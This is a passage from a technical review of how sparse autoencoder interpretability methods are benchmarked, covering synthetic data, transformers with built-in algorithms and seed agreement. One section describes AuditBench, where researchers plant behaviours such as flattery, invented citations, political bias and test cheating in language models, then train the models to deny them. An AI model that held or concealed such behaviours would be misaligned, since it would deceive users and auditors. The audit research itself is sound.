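Gondal and colleagues could copy the real scene in simulation because they had built the scene themselves and knew every factor and its possible values. Designers of synthetic SAE benchmarks don't have this knowledge of a language model's features, so their benchmarks would probably do worse than the 72% and 78% achieved with a correctly structured simulation. The disentanglement models also described each image with only ten numbers, while an SAE has thousands of latents.

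Gondal and colleagues also measured success differently. They scored the models on the photographs against the known factors, so the photographs were still a controlled test, though a more realistic one. The SAE equivalent would be using synthetic data to choose a method for a chess network, which would not show that the method helps anyone do something useful.

SAEs may have an advantage in one respect. Locatello and colleagues proved that learning disentangled factors without labels is impossible unless researchers make assumptions about the models and the data, because infinitely many sets of factors can explain the same images equally well. SAEs rely on such assumptions, and Peng and colleagues proved that under similar ones there is a single best list of features. If language models come close to meeting those assumptions, there is more reason to expect methods that recover features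 well in one setting to do so in another. However, neither proof shows that training will find the right features.

Unlike the controlled SAE tests, ImageNet measures performance on a realistic task, classifying photographs, and the tasks it predicted well also involved classifying them. Moving from synthetic vectors to steering a language model changes both the data and the goal. The vision networks also differed from one another more than recent SAE designs seem to. Even the 16 networks in the first study spanned nine points of accuracy, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement in probing across eight SAE designs developed over more than a year. An experiment on SAEs would therefore need more methods and more repeated runs than the vision studies to detect the same relationship.

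## Test designs that could predict better

A large experiment of this kind could measure how well existing tests predict realistic performance, but improving the prediction would take better tests. Researchers have already built some that address particular weaknesses in the existing ones.

### Families of synthetic models

Nobody knows the right settings for a synthetic benchmark, so results from a single configuration may depend on a wrong guess. Designers could instead generate many datasets, matching the properties that researchers can measure in a real model and varying the rest over a plausible range. They would trust a ranking of SAE methods only if it held across the datasets.

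Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did a little of this fitting when they matched the length of SynthSAEBench's activations to Pythia-160M's. A fuller version could also match how variance is spread across directions and the outlier ratio $\gamma$, which Simon and colleagues varied from about 1 to 50 in their synthetic data.

Some of the unknowns matter less than they seem to. For $N$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, the largest similarity between one direction and any other follows

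$$P(\text{largest similarity} \le x) = \left[F_D(x^2)\right]^{N-1}$$

where $F_D$ is the cumulative distribution of the squared similarity between two random directions. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a million features would have an average similarity of about 0.10 to their nearest neighbour, and a trillion features about 0.15. A few levels of overlap would therefore cover an enormous range of feature counts. Hierarchy is a more serious unknown, so the family should include datasets with no trees at all.

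The existing ablations of SynthSAEBench change one setting at a time, whereas a family would also combine changes. A single change already removed Matryoshka SAEs' lead on MCC.

Training five designs on 27 datasets would take about 40 hours on a high-end GPU. For comparison, Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an older GPU to train a single SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Using more features would take much longer, since generating 200 million training samples takes about 11 minutes with 16,384 features and about eight hours with a million.

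A dataset can match the statistics of a model's activations without having the same features. Suppose two independent features have equal strengths and firing rates. They could point along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, or along $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Both pairs produce activations with the same variance in every direction, and adding a constant vector makes the averages equal too. An SAE that learned the first pair would have an MCC of 1 on data generated from that pair and 0.71 on data generated from the second.

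All the datasets in a family could also share a false assumption, such as that every feature is a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add features that occupy curved surfaces, but they expect scoring SAEs on such data to be difficult.

### Transformers with built-in algorithms

Another limitation of synthetic vectors is that no network computes anything with them. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers that each carry out a known algorithm. For 85 of these, they started with networks made by Tracr, a tool that translates short programs directly into a transformer's weights. Tracr's networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition, so the researchers trained new networks to follow the same steps. The remaining transformer follows a simplified account of indirect object identification.

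The training method swaps activations between inputs. Suppose a program calculates $(x + y) \times z$ and stores the sum as an intermediate variable. The input (1, 2, 3) gives 9. On the input (4, 5, 6), the sum is 9. If the sum from the second input replaces the sum in the first calculation, the program outputs 9 × 3 = 27. The researchers assign the sum to a particular part of the transformer and train the network to output 27 when they make the same swap there. Swapping any part with no assigned variable should leave the answer at 9. The total loss is

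$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{assigned}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unassigned}}$$

with $w$ between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. Without the last term, parts outside the intended algorithm still affected the output. Training usually took one to eight hours per network on one GPU.

Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic InterpBench networks are by running ACDC, an automatic method that finds the parts of a network responsible for a task. They removed the other parts and measured how accurate the network remained. Across 11 tasks, the results for ordinarily trained networks correlated more closely with those for InterpBench networks than with those for Tracr networks.

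On the benchmark, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, although the two methods had performed about equally well on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. But the way the benchmark's networks were trained may have favoured ACDC. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which were very small in these networks, possibly because the researchers trained them to perfect accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because each of their networks performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition. They suggest building many algorithms into each network. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) instead distils algorithms into pre-trained language models, which could place known features among the many learned in ordinary training.

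*Sparse Transformer* (2026) comes closer to a direct test of SAEs. Some layers of its network produce a sum of a few known vectors, so researchers can check whether a method recovers them. The study compared an SAE with a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. The transcoder's directions were 53% more similar to the true vectors on average, and the SAE's error was 3.8 times as high. The network has the sparse structure that both methods assume, so a method that does well on it may not work on an ordinary model.

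Researchers can also keep an ordinary language model and control its inputs. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) scored SAEs on whether they had latents for a word in a particular grammatical position, such as "actor" as the subject. TopK SAEs reconstructed the activations well but matched these concepts less closely than SAEs trained with labels for them. This design avoids planting anything in the model, but researchers must still assume that the model uses the listed concepts.

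### Language models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in a full-sized language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each one in two ways, by training on chats that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained each resulting model not to admit the behaviour, again in two ways, which produced 56 models.

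An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigates each model without knowing the behaviour. It can always chat with the model and has at most one other tool in each test. After generating 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any of them is right. The team ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviours found |
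|---|---|
| Text completion, with automatically varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The SAE tool listed the strongest latents on 50 general prompts, after a language model had removed those that looked like noise. It helped little on any type of model. The one clear exception was a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE tool. Other tools helped more, and with two of them the agent found it in 15 runs.

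This design addresses a weakness of earlier audits, which used few models and couldn't reuse human investigators once they knew the answer. It also measures something people want. With 896 runs per tool, a difference of about four or five percentage points between two tools would be statistically significant on these models. Testing each tool requires the agent to generate about 22 million tokens, in addition to the computation needed to run a large target model.

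So far, AuditBench has compared SAEs with other tools, but not with each other. Researchers could rank SAEs by changing only the SAE and keeping the prompts, filter and agent the same. The scores would still depend partly on the agent. For example, on a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE tool listed a latent for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such clues.

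### Whether planted features resemble learned ones

Planted behaviours could be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A tendency that developed gradually over ordinary training might be spread more widely.

However, planting can also put SAEs at a disadvantage. The SAEs in AuditBench date from January 2025, so their training data can't have included activations from the altered models. If fine-tuning created a new direction, the SAEs may have no latent that represents it. Training a new SAE on each altered model would test this explanation, but would take a lot of compute for models of this size.

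The results also depend on how the researchers planted and concealed the behaviour. On models trained on documents and then on examples of evasive answers, tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. When the training on evasive answers also penalised confessions, the same tools did 3.5 points worse than chat alone. Nobody knows which procedure best imitates natural misbehaviour, so a ranking of SAEs is more trustworthy if it holds for several planting methods.

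### Broader metrics and routine controls

Proxy metrics on ordinary language models don't use planted features. Chanin's audit suggests improving probing metrics by using many more datasets and tuning the probes by cross-validation. SAEBench's interpretability test is also noisy, partly because each run scores a different random sample of latents. Researchers who test one SAE repeatedly can remove this sampling noise by scoring the same latents each time. Different SAEs have no latents in common, so comparing them fairly requires larger samples, matched for how often the latents fire.

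Researchers could also routinely run the audit's random, shuffled and perfect controls to give the scores a meaningful scale. No perfect SAE is available for a real model, but a supervised probe can be the reference instead. If a random SAE scores 0.75, a trained one 0.88 and a probe 0.94, the trained SAE covers 68% of the distance from the random SAE to the probe.

Fully random and shuffled controls need almost no training. The partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues propose as a standard check take as much compute to train as ordinary ones, so running all three versions with three seeds would add about 108 GPU-hours per design. Passing these checks would show that training improved the score, but not that the score matters for any use.

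### Feature sensitivity

A latent can look interpretable and still miss many cases of its concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* without relying on a written description of the latent, which might be wrong. They show a language model 15 texts on which the latent fires, ask it to write ten similar ones, and measure the share of the new texts on which the latent also fires. This could detect failures like absorption for any common concept, whereas SAEBench's absorption test covers only first letters.

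In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on five or fewer of the ten new texts, and 23 fired on two or fewer. Chance can't plausibly explain the 23, but it could explain some of the 82, because a latent that fires on 80% of suitable texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time.

The new texts seem suitable. Human judges, who didn't know where each text came from, looked at 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent. They rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the original examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of real examples.

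Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell as width increased in all seven SAEBench designs, including Matryoshka. This agrees with the absorption results on Gemma but conflicts with the board-game results, where wider SAEs did better.

The test excludes latents that fire rarely or that stop firing when the text is shortened. These filters removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one, so the comparison between widths covers different kinds of latents. Sensitivity also needs to be measured alongside precision, because a latent that fired on every text would have a perfect sensitivity score.

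### Agreement between random seeds

If an SAE method finds a model's real features, training it twice with different random seeds should produce similar latents. Researchers can measure this by calculating MCC between the two SAEs instead of between an SAE and a list of true features. This test requires one extra training run but no labels.

Measuring how far SAEs trained with different seeds agree on their features may reveal differences that performance scores miss. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. Song and colleagues (2025) argued that SAE research should prioritise consistency. They reached an agreement of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on language-model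 activations, and found on synthetic data that agreement tracked recovery of the true features.

This test might, for example, expose the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues kept close to random starting directions. Suppose two latents from these SAEs start at right angles to each other and to a feature, and each moves as far towards the feature as the limit allows. Each then has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature, but their similarity to each other is only 0.36. Two latents that had fully learned the feature would have a similarity of 1 to each other.

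Agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds doesn't prove that their latents are correct, because the SAEs can all share the same flaw. Absorption, for example, lowers the training loss whatever the starting point. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the main directions of variation, gives essentially the same result every time but doesn't recover features in superposition. Low agreement can also make SAEs look worse than they are, since two SAEs may span the same plane with different pairs of latents.

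### Comparisons with other methods and across models

None of these measures shows whether an SAE is better than the alternatives. In 2025 Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares interpretability methods on shared tasks. Part of it tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. The supervised method DAS did best on that part, and SAE latents did no better than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also compares neurons with SAE latents as the parts of circuits. Its main claim, that circuits made of neurons can be sparse, weakens one reason for using SAEs. Such benchmarks make comparisons with other methods routine, but researchers still chose most of the tasks because they understood them.

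Tests of practical use should also give every method the same amount of time and compute. AuditBench limits how much the agent writes but doesn't count the output of its tools or the time and compute needed to prepare them. An SAE that takes 12 GPU-hours to train and saves half a GPU-hour per investigation recovers its training time only after 24 investigations.

Public SAEs could make it easier to test across models. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3 models, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites separate collections for Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen. But when each team uses its own design and training settings, a difference between collections could come from the model, the design or the training. SAEBench avoids this by training seven designs in the same way on two models. Training those seven designs in the same way on more model families would be more useful for testing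 predictions than another large collection with a single design.

### A staged procedure

Researchers could use the quick tests to reject some SAE methods, then run the slow tests only on the methods that remain. The table shows an illustrative plan for 20 methods, based on the training times above.

| Stage | Methods tested | What researchers do | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic family | 20 | Train one SAE per method on each of 27 datasets | About 160 GPU-hours |
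| Language-model metrics | The best 10 and two rejected ones | Train three SAEs per method on each of two models | About 860 GPU-hours |
| Held-out realistic tasks | The best four and four rejected ones | Compare the same SAEs with the best other methods | None |

Training all 20 methods on the two language models would take about 1,440 GPU-hours, so this plan saves roughly 30%. The saving on realistic tasks could be larger, because the plan tests only eight methods on them.

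A method should be rejected only if it fails on nearly every dataset in the family, because a procedure based only on Korznikov's independent features would have eliminated Matryoshka SAEs, the design that did best on five SAEBench metrics. Errors also accumulate across stages. If the synthetic tests wrongly reject the best method 10% of the time and the language-model metrics reject it 30% of the time, it reaches the realistic tasks only 63% of the time.

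Researchers would also try rejected methods on the realistic tasks, to check whether the simple tests had excluded any that perform better than the selected ones. Choosing these extra methods at random prevents researchers from keeping only their favourites. Eight methods are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but repeated rounds would add evidence.

### Going straight to realistic tasks

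Some researchers would skip most of this and focus on practical tasks, as the DeepMind team advises. Audits that once needed teams of people can now be run hundreds of times by automated agents, which strengthens their case.

AuditBench also shows why researchers keep using quick tests and how those tests can mislead them. Running full investigations for every design decision would have been too slow, so Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the models by checking whether the outputs contained useful clues. Tools that did well on such checks often failed to help the agent.

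Someone deciding whether to use an existing SAE is clearly better off trying it and the best alternative on the task itself, because no synthetic score would change what to do with the result. Someone designing a new SAE also needs to find the cause of a poor result, which on a realistic task could be the latents, their descriptions, the agent or the task. Simple tests can isolate one cause at a time, as the synthetic data of Simon and colleagues did for dead latents. Tests used to find and fix faults don't have to rank methods correctly, so they can be worth running even before anyone establishes that their rankings predict realistic performance.
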